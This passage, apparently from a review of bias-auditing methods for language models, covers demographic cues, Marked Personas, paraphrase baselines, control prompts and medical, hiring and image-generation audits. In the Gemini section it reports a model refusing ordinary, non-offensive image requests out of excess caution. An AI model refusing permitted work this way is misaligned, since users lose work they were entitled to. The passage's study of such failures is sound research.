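The kind of cue in a prompt mattered more than the race it conveyed. Changes were more similar between Black and White users with the same kind of cue than between two Black users with different kinds of cue, for whom the correlation averaged about 0.66.

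These correlations partly measure the effect of adding anything to the prompt. The lists of names produced almost identical changes even though they hardly overlapped, and Black and White names also produced almost identical changes. The memory note itself probably caused this similarity. A note with an irrelevant fact, such as the user's favourite fruit, would test this. Subtracting the same uncued answer from both cued answers also raises every correlation somewhat, because any random error in the uncued answer appears in both changes.

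The direction of the racial gap also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue produced a gap favouring Black users and another produced a gap favouring White users, with 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap. A tester who used a single cue would have found a different direction from the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. But most gaps from names and conversations were close to zero, and with this many prompts even a tiny gap can have a narrow interval. The reversals therefore show that the direction is unreliable, but they don't show that the models treat users very differently.

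Tonneau and colleagues traced part of the variation to how well each model recognized the cue. They asked the models to identify the user's race as Black, White or unknown. This is how often each answered "Black" for the Black users:

| Cue | Llama-3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Names, depending on the list | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
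| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

A test that uses names may therefore find no gap because the model rarely takes the user to be Black. The model's stated guess about the user's race is only a rough guide to what influences its advice. But in statistical models that included both the inferred race and the race the cue was meant to convey, the inferred race had the larger effect wherever it was significant.

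A cue can also change a model's answers without the model inferring the user's group from it. OLMo2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than any other model's. The ratios of its Black to White outcomes were 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 in the three tasks. Reading level is one possible explanation, since it predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. The translations lowered the reading level and the earlier conversations raised it.

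The dialect comparison again uses the question with no cue as its White reference. Llama and OLMo2 classified nearly all users without a cue as White, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". The same pair of prompts therefore compares Black users with White users in Llama and OLMo2, but with users of unspecified race in GPT-5.2.

### Testing each cue separately

Arguably, these inconsistencies are not errors, because each cue occurs in real use. Some users write in African American English, some state their race, and some have a name stored in an assistant's memory. A model that gives worse legal advice in response to one of these cues harms those users, whether or not it has inferred their race. Tonneau and colleagues largely agree, and recommend using several cues that people actually produce and reporting each result separately, together with the range.

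This is a good defence of testing each cue, but it limits the conclusion. A result for dialect supports a claim about how the model treats people who write in that dialect, and many Black Americans don't. The remedy also depends on the cause. Training the model to understand the dialect better could help people who write in it, but would not help a user whom the model treats differently because of a stated race. The defence also doesn't cover prompts that hardly anyone writes, such as a question from a user who introduces himself as an Anglo American.

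Averaging over cues seems to offer a single answer, but it removes only some of the errors. Suppose that cue *c* produces the gap

*G*(*c*) = *s*(*c*) × *g* + *b*(*c*),

where *g* is the group effect, *s*(*c*) is the share of cases in which the model recognizes the group, and *b*(*c*) is the effect of everything else the cue changes. If the values of *b* are unrelated accidents, such as the second meaning of one word, they tend to cancel as the tester adds more cues. If they point in the same direction, they don't. "White", "Caucasian" and "European American" all state something that American writers usually omit, so an average over the three still contains much of the marking effect.

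Averaging results across cues can also understate a group effect if the model rarely recognizes the group from some of them. Suppose the true group effect is −5 percentage points, there are no other effects, and recognition rates are like GPT-5.2's, about 99% for an explicit statement and 10% for dialect. The measured gap would be −4.95 points for the statement and −0.5 for dialect, an average of about −2.7, which is little more than half the true effect. Dividing each gap by its recognition rate would correct this example, but it would fail for OLMo2, whose answers change with dialect even though it doesn't recognize the group.

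An average can also hide differences in treatment. If a model favours Black users by four points when they state their race and disfavours them by four points when they write in dialect, the equal-weight average is zero, although neither set of users receives equal treatment.

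## Stories, personas and images that name a group

A request for a rating or a decision specifies what the answer is about, but a model that writes a story or draws a picture also has to choose a subject, and a group term in the prompt can supply one. For example, a model may write about medicine when asked to describe "a doctor" and about being Black when asked to describe "a Black doctor". The two texts can have little in common even if they are equally respectful.

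Such a difference is partly reasonable, because the tester brought up race. It can still do harm if Black characters are mostly described by their heritage and White characters by their hobbies and jobs. A sentiment score will usually not show this, since a text about heritage can be as positive as one about hobbies.

### Marked Personas

Cheng and colleagues designed their method, Marked Personas, to find such differences without a prepared list of stereotypes. They asked models for personas, short descriptions of an imagined individual, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The groups combined five races or ethnicities (Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern and White) with three genders (man, woman and nonbinary). Six prompts per group, 15 samples per prompt and two models gave 2,700 personas. The models were the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 available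 in December 2022 and May 2023, so the findings are now mainly of historical interest.

The next step was to find the words that distinguish one group's personas from another's. Comparing raw frequencies doesn't work well, because a word that occurs twice in one set and never in the other has an infinite ratio. Cheng and colleagues used a method that Monroe and colleagues published in 2008, which adds a prior, a number of imaginary occurrences based on how common the word is in the rest of the collection. For a word that occurs *y*ᵢ times in set *i*, which has *n*ᵢ words in total, the log-odds are

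*L*ᵢ = log [(*y*ᵢ + α) / (*n*ᵢ + α₀ − *y*ᵢ − α)],

where α is the prior for that word and α₀ is the sum of the priors for all words. The difference between two sets is then divided by its approximate standard error:

*z* = (*L*₁ − *L*₂) / √[1/(*y*₁ + α) + 1/(*y*₂ + α)].

A word counts as distinguishing the first set if *z* is above 1.96. The prior shrinks the ratios of rare words, and the standard error is large for words with few occurrences, so one or two chance appearances aren't enough for a word to qualify.

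The method compares personas of a racial group with all the White personas, and personas of a gender with all the personas of men. A word distinguishes a combined group, such as Black women, only if it passes both comparisons. This rule is meant to find words particular to the combination, but it also includes others. "Her" is on GPT-4's list for Black women because two thirds of the White personas describe men or nonbinary people. Comparing Black women directly with White women would probably remove it.

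These are some of the distinguishing words:

| Personas | Words |
|---|---|
| White | blue, fair, blonde, pale, freckles |
| Black | strength, resilience, community, braids |
| Asian | almond-shaped, petite, smooth, heritage |
| Middle Eastern | headscarf, religious, traditional, culture |
| Latine | vibrant, passionate, family, heritage |
| Nonbinary | gender, identity, norms, expectations |

None of the words on the main lists had negative sentiment. On a scale from −1 to +1, the personas' average sentiment was 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5. Cheng and colleagues argue that the praise is a problem because it reduces people to their group and repeats old tropes, such as the Black woman who can endure anything. The pattern also appeared in stories. Apart from the group terms, the only words that distinguished stories about the unmarked groups were neutral ones such as "town" and "shop".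 Stories about Asian people featured martial arts, and stories about women of color often described a determined person who had worked hard.

GPT-3.5's White personas contained more words from an existing list of Black stereotypes than its Black personas did, partly because the list includes "tall" and "athletic", which the model also used to describe White men. The models used more of the listed words than human writers had in an earlier study by Kambhatla and colleagues. In that study, Black and White Americans described themselves, then imagined being a given race. The descriptions of an imagined Black person contained the most stereotypes. Naming race may therefore affect human writers too, although people who had to imagine being Black also had less experience to draw on.

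### Choosing the reference

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that every persona in their study has an explicit label. Their White personas therefore show what the models wrote when the prompt included the word "White", which may differ from what they write about a person whose race isn't mentioned. The word lists suggest that the label had an effect. GPT-4's words for White people include "privileges", and also "or", "could", "might" and "vary", which would be natural in a text about White people in general but odd in a self-description. One of GPT-3.5's texts begins with the claim that a white man is "generally tall and athletic".

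An invented example shows how much the reference matters. Suppose a tester collects 10,000 words of description for each of three prompts, with α set to 5 for each word below and α₀ set to 1,000.

| Word | "a Black man" | "a White man" | "a person" | *z* against "a White man" | *z* against "a person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| skin | 80 | 90 | 10 | −0.8 | 6.2 |
| proud | 40 | 10 | 12 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
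| family | 40 | 15 | 38 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

When the model's descriptions of "a Black man" are compared with its descriptions of "a White man", the distinguishing words are "proud" and "family". When they are compared with descriptions of "a person", the words are "skin" and "proud". The model mentions skin whenever the prompt names a race, so comparing with "a White man" cancels that effect, while comparing with "a person" leaves it in. The model mentions family about as often for a Black man as for anybody, but less often for "a White man", perhaps because those descriptions mention eye colour and sunburn instead. A researcher who saw only the first list might wrongly conclude that the model stereotypes Black men as devoted to their families.

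"Proud" is on both lists, so it is the best candidate for a group effect. But "a person" also leaves gender open. Many recent models write mostly about women by default, so a real list made by comparison with that prompt would probably include "he" and "beard". A tester interested only in race should use "a man" instead.

### How much of it comes from the label

Explicit labels can't be the whole explanation if the same words appear when a prompt suggests the group another way. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* compares nine kinds of prompt on the same 15 groups, using five open-weight models. The prompts indicate the group with a name ("Ms. Garcia"), a descriptor ("a Hispanic woman") or a phrase like an entry on a form ("a person of race/ethnicity 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'"). They assign the role directly ("You are…"), in the third person ("Think of…"), or through an interview in which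 the persona has already answered questions about their identity.

The researchers counted distinguishing words with the Marked Personas method. Their regression coefficients imply roughly these numbers of words per group in self-descriptions, averaged over the groups:

| Model | Descriptor, direct | Name, direct | Descriptor, interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 35 | 17 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28 | 14 | 17 |
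| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9 | 5 | 6 |

Replacing the explicit label with a name cut the number of distinguishing words by about half in every model. If a name conveyed the group as well as a label does, the label would account for about half of those words. That estimate is probably too high, because Tonneau and colleagues found that models often don't infer race from a name. Some surnames also suggested a different background. The Black names included Jeanbaptiste, and one model described Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris.

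The interview avoids this difficulty because the prompt still states the race, yet the count fell by 38% to 50%. So the effect of a race word depends largely on how the prompt introduces it. An interviewer who asks about race gives the persona a reason to mention it, much as the registry sentence would in the earlier doctor example. The model may then be less likely to focus on race when the interviewer next asks for a self-description. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the interview also changed the length and layout of the prompt.

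Missing data may explain part of the drop for Gemma. It often answered interviews as an AI assistant instead of playing the role, and for some groups it did so every time. The researchers removed those answers, and with fewer texts, fewer words can reach a *z* of 1.96. Llama-3.3-70B and the two OLMo models failed to play the role in at most 2.4% of cases, so their results don't have this problem.

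A distinguishing word isn't necessarily a stereotype, so the researchers also checked for four themes that Cheng and colleagues had criticized: resilience in Black personas, heritage and culture in non-White ones, religion in Middle Eastern ones, and gender identity in nonbinary ones. Names and interviews both significantly lowered the share of self-descriptions that contained each theme in all five models.

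The prompt format had its largest effect on the language of the answers. When English prompts of the "Think of a Hispanic woman" type asked OLMo-2-32B for self-descriptions of Hispanic people, 98.8% of the answers were not in English. In the interviews that stated the same ethnicity, every answer was in English. A tester could therefore find a large difference in language between Hispanic and other personas, or none, depending on the format used.

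### When models disagree about White personas

Both of these studies measure other groups by their distance from White personas. If two models portray White people differently, that distance can differ between them even when they portray every other group the same way. *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a clear case of this in companion chatbots, which act as a user's friend or partner.

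They had three models answer questionnaires about aggression and submissiveness while playing a persona. Each prompt stated an income level, race, gender and age, and the combinations made 300 personas. Every persona answered each questionnaire three times. Aggression scores can range from 29 to 145, and the average predicted scores were:

| Race in the prompt | GPT-5-nano | Ministral-14B | Qwen 3.5-9B | Highest minus lowest |
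|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 96.9 | 76.3 | 94.2 | 20.6 |
| Asian | 89.1 | 84.0 | 97.4 | 13.4 |
| Black | 100.5 | 97.1 | 103.2 | 6.1 |
| Hispanic | 99.4 | 97.2 | 103.3 | 6.1 |
| Indigenous | 103.3 | 108.2 | 106.9 | 5.0 |

The models gave similar scores to Black, Hispanic and Indigenous personas. They differed more on Asian personas and most on White ones, mainly because Ministral scored White personas so low.

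In Ministral, Black personas score 20.8 points higher than White personas on aggression, compared with 3.6 points higher in GPT-5-nano. The gap is larger in Ministral because its score for White personas is 20.6 points lower than GPT-5-nano's. Its score for Black personas is also lower, by 3.4 points. When the baseline is the average of all five races instead of the White score, Black personas score 4.5 points above it in Ministral and 2.7 in GPT-5-nano.

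A user who asks Ministral for a White companion and then for a Black one will still get noticeably different answers. But the size of this gap is a poor measure of what the model has learned about Black people, and training it on better portrayals of them might leave most of the gap in place.

Wang and colleagues' prompts name White people explicitly, so the scores show that the models disagree about the label "White", not about what an "unmarked" persona looks like, as the paper concludes. Without a persona of unstated race, nobody can tell whether the label lowered Ministral's score or the other race labels raised it. Differences in how the models use a rating scale don't explain the pattern well. GPT-5-nano, for example, almost never chose the midpoint on the aggression items, but that tendency should affect all the races, not mainly one.

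Some results don't depend on the White baseline. All three models scored Asian men and women as more submissive than White people of the same gender, and more submissive than Black, Hispanic and Indigenous people, so the result holds with any of these four groups as the baseline. The result for aggression in Black personas is weaker. They score as more aggressive than White personas in all three models, but the difference isn't statistically reliable in GPT-5-nano, and they score as less aggressive than Indigenous personas in all three.

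The label can also influence the people who judge the output. Wang and colleagues interviewed 12 users of companion chatbots, who chose a race for a new companion and then talked to two versions of it. One version was told to bring up its race, and the other was told to have no race at all. Most participants preferred the version told to have no race, and some felt it did a better job of playing the race they had chosen. Testers who use human raters should therefore hide the prompt, or the raters may find a group difference that isn't in the text.

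### Image prompts and the Gemini episode

Image generators raise the same problems, and developers may adjust them in ways that affect only some versions of a prompt. In the best-known example, Google paused Gemini's ability to draw people in February 2024, about three weeks after launching it. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over the system's apparent refusal to draw White people. In Google's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan acknowledged that some of the pictures were inaccurate or even offensive.

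Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes the two causes Raghavan gave. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious" than Google intended and refused prompts that weren't inherently offensive.

These faults can affect different versions of a prompt. Tuning for a range of people makes sense when a user asks for "a veterinarian" without specifying a race, but it shouldn't apply when the user asks for a particular kind of person. 9to5Google quotes Google as saying that Gemini should fulfil requests such as "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog". A prompt for a Viking falls between these cases because it contains no race word, but the historical setting makes most readers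 expect a White person. A system that checks only for race words would treat the race as unspecified.

Excess caution is more likely to affect explicit prompts, because a race word can make a harmless request look sensitive. Google confirmed that Gemini wrongly refused some requests, but denied wanting it to refuse to depict any particular group. The claim that White people were especially affected comes from users' complaints, which don't compare matched prompts and so can't establish how much more often Gemini refused to draw a White veterinarian than a Black one. In text generation, a refusal can depend on the prompt's wording alone. For two of the six prompts in Marked Personas, all of ChatGPT's answers looked like refusals, whatever the group.

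Tuning that affects only prompts that don't name a group can make a system look fairer than it is. Suppose a generator places 80% of White veterinarians and 60% of Black ones in a well-equipped clinic, whether or not the prompt mentions race. Before tuning, 95% of the people it draws for "a veterinarian" are White and the rest are Black, so 79% of those pictures show a well-equipped clinic, 19 percentage points more than for "a Black veterinarian". After tuning, half of the people drawn for "a veterinarian" are Black, so the figure drops to 70% and the gap to 10 points. Comparing "a White veterinarian" with "a Black veterinarian" would show a 20-point gap both before and after, because the tuning didn't change how the generator depicts either group.

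As in the urn experiment, testers who ignore refusals can miss a difference between groups, so they need to count refusals separately for each version of the prompt.

Pictures do allow a check that ratings don't, because the tester can see whom the model drew. Among the pictures for "a veterinarian", the tester can separate those that appear to show White people from those that appear to show Black people, then compare each set with the explicit prompt for the same group. With invented figures for the share of pictures set on a city street, the result might be:

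| Apparent race | Prompt names no race | Prompt names the race |
|---|---|---|
| White | 20% | 25% |
| Black | 30% | 50% |

Each row holds apparent race constant, so the difference between its columns is due to naming race, which adds 5 points for White veterinarians and 20 for Black ones. The racial gap is 10 points when the prompt doesn't mention race (first column) and 25 points when it does (second column). A test that used only explicit prompts would show the 25-point gap, although 15 of those points appear only when the prompt mentions race.

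The check needs enough pictures of each group, which a strong default can prevent, as it would in the later Gemini model that Balestri tested. Tuning for diversity could supply the missing pictures but also spoil the comparison. For example, software could add race words to the user's prompt before the image model receives it. The tester's "a veterinarian" would then reach the model as "a Black veterinarian", and naming the group would seem to have no effect because both prompts named it. A tester needs to see the final prompt to rule this out.

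## Decision audits that add control prompts

In a decision audit, a tester has a model decide something about a person, such as whether to order a scan or approve a loan, and changes the person's demographic group to see whether the decision changes. Unlike a picture, a "yes" or "no" doesn't show which group the model assumed when the prompt didn't specify one, so the tester needs additional prompts to find out.

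Yang and colleagues reran several published audits with one such addition, the paraphrase baseline described earlier.

### The paraphrase baseline step by step

One of their prompts is a message from a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes ache after she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one of the message's 58 tokens (the words and word pieces a model processes). The matching paraphrase also changes one token, turning a "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one. Neither edit should affect what she needs to do about the ache.

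For each prompt, a tester who follows the method

1. swaps the group and calculates the share of tokens that changed;
2. has another language model paraphrase the original, changing nearly the same share of tokens (within half a percentage point);
3. records the probability that the tested model gives each possible answer for the original, the swap and the paraphrase;
4. measures how far the swap moved these probabilities and how far the paraphrase moved them;
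5. subtracts the paraphrase's distance from the swap's, and tests whether the average difference is above zero.

Matching the share of tokens matters because larger paraphrases change more answers, so a one-word swap would look harmless next to a paraphrase that rewrote half the message. When paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer about whether a patient could manage at home in 6% of cases, compared with 14% when they changed 60%.

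The simplest distance is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes. It misses a drop in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, because the answer is still "yes". Yang and colleagues prefer measures that use the probabilities themselves, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the answer probabilities before and after the edit, and *M* is their average, then

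JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), where KL(*P* ‖ *M*) = Σₖ *P*(*k*) log₂ [*P*(*k*) / *M*(*k*)].

The result is 0 if the edit changes nothing and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap. For the drop from 0.95 to 0.85, it is about 0.02. In simulations, this measure detected moderate effects that the flip rate usually missed.

Yang and colleagues checked the method with two cases where they knew what to expect. As a positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase. As a negative control, they kept the question but made the patient a year older. Four of the five measures showed no effect, and the fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046). The positive control is easy, so it doesn't show that the method can detect a subtle bias.

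### Published audits with a paraphrase added

Yang and colleagues used 919 medical exam questions from MedQA in which the patient's gender shouldn't affect the diagnosis. An 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers after a gender swap and 14.1% after a paraphrase, which served as the baseline. The difference was not significant. A 70-billion-parameter version changed fewer answers overall, but it changed more after a gender swap (7.4%) than after a paraphrase (6.0%, p = 0.038).

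MedPerturb (Gourabathina et al., 2025) pairs 100 patient descriptions with three questions about what care the patient needs. Its four edits swap the patient's gender, remove it, make the writing more hesitant, or make it more colourful. Combining the edits and questions with two Llama models and five measures gave 120 tests, of which 5 were significant after correction. All 5 were for colourful writing in the smaller model, so neither gender edit produced a significant result.

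When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender, the larger Llama model's answers to two of the three questions changed more than when they reran the same prompt, but no more than when they paraphrased it. This suggests that the model is unstable, which is a different problem from bias, but a patient could still get different advice because the note says "she".

DiscrimEval, from Tamkin and colleagues (2023), consists of yes-or-no decisions about people. Yang and colleagues used 70 scenarios that state the person's age, race and gender, and compared 14 changed profiles with that of a 60-year-old White man. In Llama-3.1-70B, changing "white" to "Black" raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The increases were 0.69 for Asian, 0.77 for Hispanic and 0.89 for Native American. But none of the 14 changes had an effect significantly different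 from the paraphrase baseline in either Llama model.

The tests show that changing race moved the answers no more than rewording did, but they don't rule out that changing race moved them in a consistent direction. The five measures in the tests ignore whether an edit made "yes" more or less likely, whereas the increase of 1.00 is a signed average, so upward and downward shifts partly cancel in it. Suppose that paraphrases raise the log-odds by 1.5 in half the scenarios and lower them by 1.5 in the other half, while "Black" raises them by 1.0 in every scenario. The paraphrases then move the answers further, but only "Black" consistently favours one group.

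For questions about direction, Yang and colleagues use a signed regression. They applied it to Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies, by having two Qwen3 models decide whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Let *d*ᵢ be +1 if the swap turns a man into a woman and −1 if it turns a woman into a man, and let Δᵢ be the resulting change in the log-odds of "professor". The model is

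Δᵢ = β*d*ᵢ + εᵢ,

where εᵢ is random variation. In 4,472 biographies, β was about −0.5 for both models, so making the person a woman cut the odds of "professor" by roughly 40%. The flip rate would have hidden this. It exceeded the baseline by less than one percentage point because both models were usually very sure of the profession.

This result is also easier to interpret than most. English biographies nearly always contain "he" or "she", so neither version states a gender that writers would normally leave out.

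On Q-Pain, a 2021 set of cases about pain treatment, 5 of 28 comparisons between groups were significant for GPT-2 Large, one of the models in the original study. Most of those 5 showed Asian men being refused treatment more often. Paraphrasing alone produced significant changes in 18 of 28 comparisons, including 4 of the same 5. This doesn't rule out a racial effect, because two significant effects can differ in size. But when Yang and colleagues tested for a racial effect directly, using the signed regression with paraphrases as the comparison, they found no disadvantage for Black or Asian patients in GPT-2 or two newer models.

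A null result in these audits is weak evidence that a model is fair. Apart from MedQA, the medical datasets have only 50 to 100 cases. Paraphrases can also change the meaning, for instance by making a patient sound less reliable. This raises the baseline and makes a real group effect harder to detect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Their preferred measures also need the model's answer probabilities, which companies don't provide for some closed models.

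### Why a paraphrase can't rule out a marking effect

A paraphrase such as "a physician" for "a doctor" leaves race unmentioned, so it doesn't control for the effect of naming a group.

In the earlier invented example, "a Black doctor" scored 0.62 and "a White doctor" 0.60, a gap of +0.02, even though the group effect was −0.05. If one-word paraphrases move the score by only 0.01, the gap is larger than the effect of paraphrasing. The tester can conclude that the model responds to the swap, but would be wrong to conclude that it favours Black doctors.

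The signed regression doesn't help either. If any edit lowers the score, that effect cancels when half the swaps go from White to Black and half go the other way. But each swap also adds or removes the odd phrase "White doctor", and that effect doesn't cancel, so the regression would give +0.02.

In DiscrimEval, naming any of the four minority groups raised the chance of a "yes" compared with "white". The model may have favoured minority applicants, or the word "white" may have lowered the score, as Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect it does in sentiment tests. Running the same scenarios with no race stated would help to tell these explanations apart.

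### Controls for naming a group

Several kinds of prompt address marking more directly:

| Control | Example | What it measures | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified version | "a doctor" | The effect of adding a group term | The model may already assume a race |
| Explicit majority version | "a White doctor" | The gap when every prompt states race | The phrase may be odd or recall arguments about racism |
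| Irrelevant attribute | "a left-handed doctor" | The effect of mentioning a personal detail | It doesn't raise the subject of race |
| Placeholder | "a [RACE] doctor" | The effect of mentioning race without giving one | The model may take it for an unfinished form |
| Several terms per group | "Black", "African American" | Whether a result depends on one word | All the terms may share the same marking effect |

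The irrelevant attribute becomes more useful as a pair. Most people are right-handed and writers rarely say so, which makes "a right-handed doctor" an explicit majority prompt for a trait that should have no bearing on the decision. If the mention of a default is what lowers the score for "a White doctor", "a right-handed doctor" should score low too. In the invented example, "a left-handed doctor" would score 0.67 and "a right-handed doctor" 0.60. The tester can then subtract one gap from the other:

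(Black − White) − (left-handed − right-handed) = (0.62 − 0.60) − (0.67 − 0.60) = −0.05.

This subtraction recovers the group effect only under the strong assumption that stating a default has the same effect for handedness as for race. If the word "White" lowers scores because of its association with supremacist movements, the subtraction doesn't remove that effect, since "right-handed" has no such association.

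The placeholder is meant to fill this gap by mentioning race without specifying one. Square brackets work poorly in a finished prompt because a model may respond with a request to fill them in. A line such as "Race: not recorded" serves the same purpose with wording that appears on real forms. It still can't separate the effect of the word "White" from the effect of the person being White, and "not recorded" may suggest careless paperwork.

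### Emergency cases with and without a label

Medical researchers have used unspecified versions more than researchers in most other fields. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Omar, Soffer and colleagues audited nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic, as TechTarget reported. Each case appeared with 31 different descriptions of the patient and once with none, producing more than 1.7 million answers. The researchers compared these answers with a physician's judgment and with each model's own answer to the version without a description, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025).

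A later review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, summarizes the results. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for other groups. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients than for low- and middle-income patients.

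A general effect of describing the patient can't explain all of this, because it would push every described patient in the same direction by about the same amount. But a particular description can also have a marking effect. A doctor who reads that a patient with a broken wrist is gay may wonder why the note mentions it, and a concern about mental health is one possible reason. A note that the patient is straight would test this. If "straight" also led to more mental health assessments, the mention of sexuality would account for at least part of the effect.

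"Unhoused" differs from the other labels because it can be medically relevant. A patient without housing may need a different discharge plan, and doctors might reasonably screen such patients for depression more often. *Nature Medicine*'s reviewers could fairly call a difference here a bias only if it went beyond what the patient's situation justified. A physician's judgment is more useful for deciding that than a control case with no demographic label.

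The effect of "unhoused" was even clearer in OpenEvidence, a clinical system that bases its answers on medical literature. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* (2026) applied the same kind of test to it, with 100 cases and 20 labels. Its recommendations on triage, tests and treatment were consistent across labels, but those on mental health screening were not:

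| Patient described as | Responses recommending mental health screening |
|---|---|
| (no description) | 9% |
| transgender | 22–24% |
| a Black transgender woman | 47% |
| unhoused | 78–87% |

The higher figure for Black transgender women could mean that the model responds to the combination of identities, or that each added detail raises the rate, since that description has more details than "transgender" alone. A description with several irrelevant details, such as "a tall, left-handed vegetarian", would help distinguish these explanations.

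The difference between labelled and control prompts doesn't go in the same direction in every task. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) used 100 synthetic cases and a neutral control, and found that the models recommended mental health referrals less often for some labelled groups than for the control. If labels have a marking effect on these referrals, its direction must depend on the medical problem, so a tester can't measure it in one audit and subtract it in another.

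### Pain treatment with labels and names

The audit by Young and Matthews has no version of the prompt that leaves demographics unspecified. Every comparison is with a White man, either described as one or given a name such as Todd Walsh. Besides the small study of four models described earlier, they ran a larger one with 24 configurations of 17 models. It used the same six cases and, for most configurations, the 50 main cases from Q-Pain.

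None of the 1,386 comparisons in the larger study remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. This is stronger than a non-significant result because it rules out larger average differences in this task. The evidence on opioids is less precise, and nine of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room to offer one to anyone else more often.

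When Young and Matthews corrected for multiple tests only within each configuration, six differences remained significant. All six came from prompts with explicit labels, and in each a Black patient got a higher pain rating or more opioid offers than the White man. Young and Matthews suggest that safety training may make models careful when a prompt states race, but they didn't test this. Marking the reference patient as "White" could also have lowered his score, but then Asian and Hispanic patients should have scored higher than him too, and none of their differences remained significant. This suggests that the label "Black" explains the differences, although comparing against a prompt that states no race would be a better test.

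In the newsletter *AI-Rx*, Patel describes another audit of pain treatment that did include an unspecified version. The ten models tested recommended more or stronger opioids for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+, and also rated these groups at high risk of addiction. The difference for Black patients is in the same direction as the six that Young and Matthews found. The addiction ratings are a reason not to describe such differences as favourable treatment.

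In the smaller study, Gemma 3 rated patients from the other seven groups slightly higher than White men, but the size of the difference varied with the White man's name. Young and Matthews had used two names per group, and the average difference was 0.133 points against Greg Baker and only 0.010 against Todd Walsh. A tester who had used only Greg Baker might have reported that the model takes White men's pain less seriously, which is why one name per group isn't enough. The ratings differ so little, however, that chance could explain the split.

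They also measured a noise floor, the rate at which a model changes its answer when given the same prompt again. In the larger study, changing the patient's identity changed the answer more often than this by a median of only half a percentage point. The noise floor is a less demanding comparison than a paraphrase baseline, since the prompt doesn't change at all.

In a pilot, the case descriptions included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models repeated that rating every time. Race could not affect those models' answers, so the test could have completely hidden a racial gap. Young and Matthews replaced the rating with a description of how the patient behaved.

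### An audit with names only

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) used no demographic labels and varied only the applicant's name. The study sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models. Earlier work on charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalized some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal occurred elsewhere, and fixed their main test before collecting data. None of their 36 planned contrasts was statistically significant after correction.

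They also planted disparities of known size and found that their measurements tracked those sizes. This test makes it less likely that the audit missed a large gap through poor statistics. It doesn't show that the models recognized the intended groups from the names, which models often failed to do in the experiments by Tonneau and colleagues.

Other features of the audit mattered more than the names. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any measured demographic effect. When two applications were identical except for one visible detail, the models always called a tie, whether the detail was race or a hobby. The hobby, an irrelevant-attribute control, shows that these ties are not a special response to race. The models also nearly always recognized a transparent audit as an audit, so a tie may be weak evidence of how they would treat two real applicants.

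### A worked design

Suppose a clinic wants to use a model to decide which doctors to interview, and a tester wants to know whether it disfavours Black applicants. The tester writes summaries of applications for a post in family medicine. Each begins with a phrase such as "a doctor with nine years of experience" and ends by asking for a "yes" or "no" on an interview. The versions of each summary differ only in these words:

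| Purpose | Wording |
|---|---|
| Unspecified | "a doctor" |
| Black | "a Black doctor", "an African American doctor" |
| White | "a White doctor", "a European American doctor" |
| Irrelevant detail, usually unstated | "a right-handed doctor" |
| Irrelevant detail, more often stated | "a left-handed doctor" |
| Race mentioned but not given | "a doctor (race not recorded)" |
| General sensitivity | 19 one-word paraphrases of the unspecified version |
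| Positive control | "two years of experience" instead of nine |

Each prompt contains only one summary, so the model can't detect the test by comparing two versions. A separate set of prompts replaces the race labels with at least ten names per group. In another request, the tester asks the model to guess each named applicant's race.

Before collecting data, the tester chooses the main comparison, which is Black minus White, averaged over the two terms for each group. The number of applications limits what the test can find. Young and Matthews use a standard formula for the smallest average difference that a test will detect 80% of the time:

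smallest detectable difference = 2.80 × *s* / √*n*.

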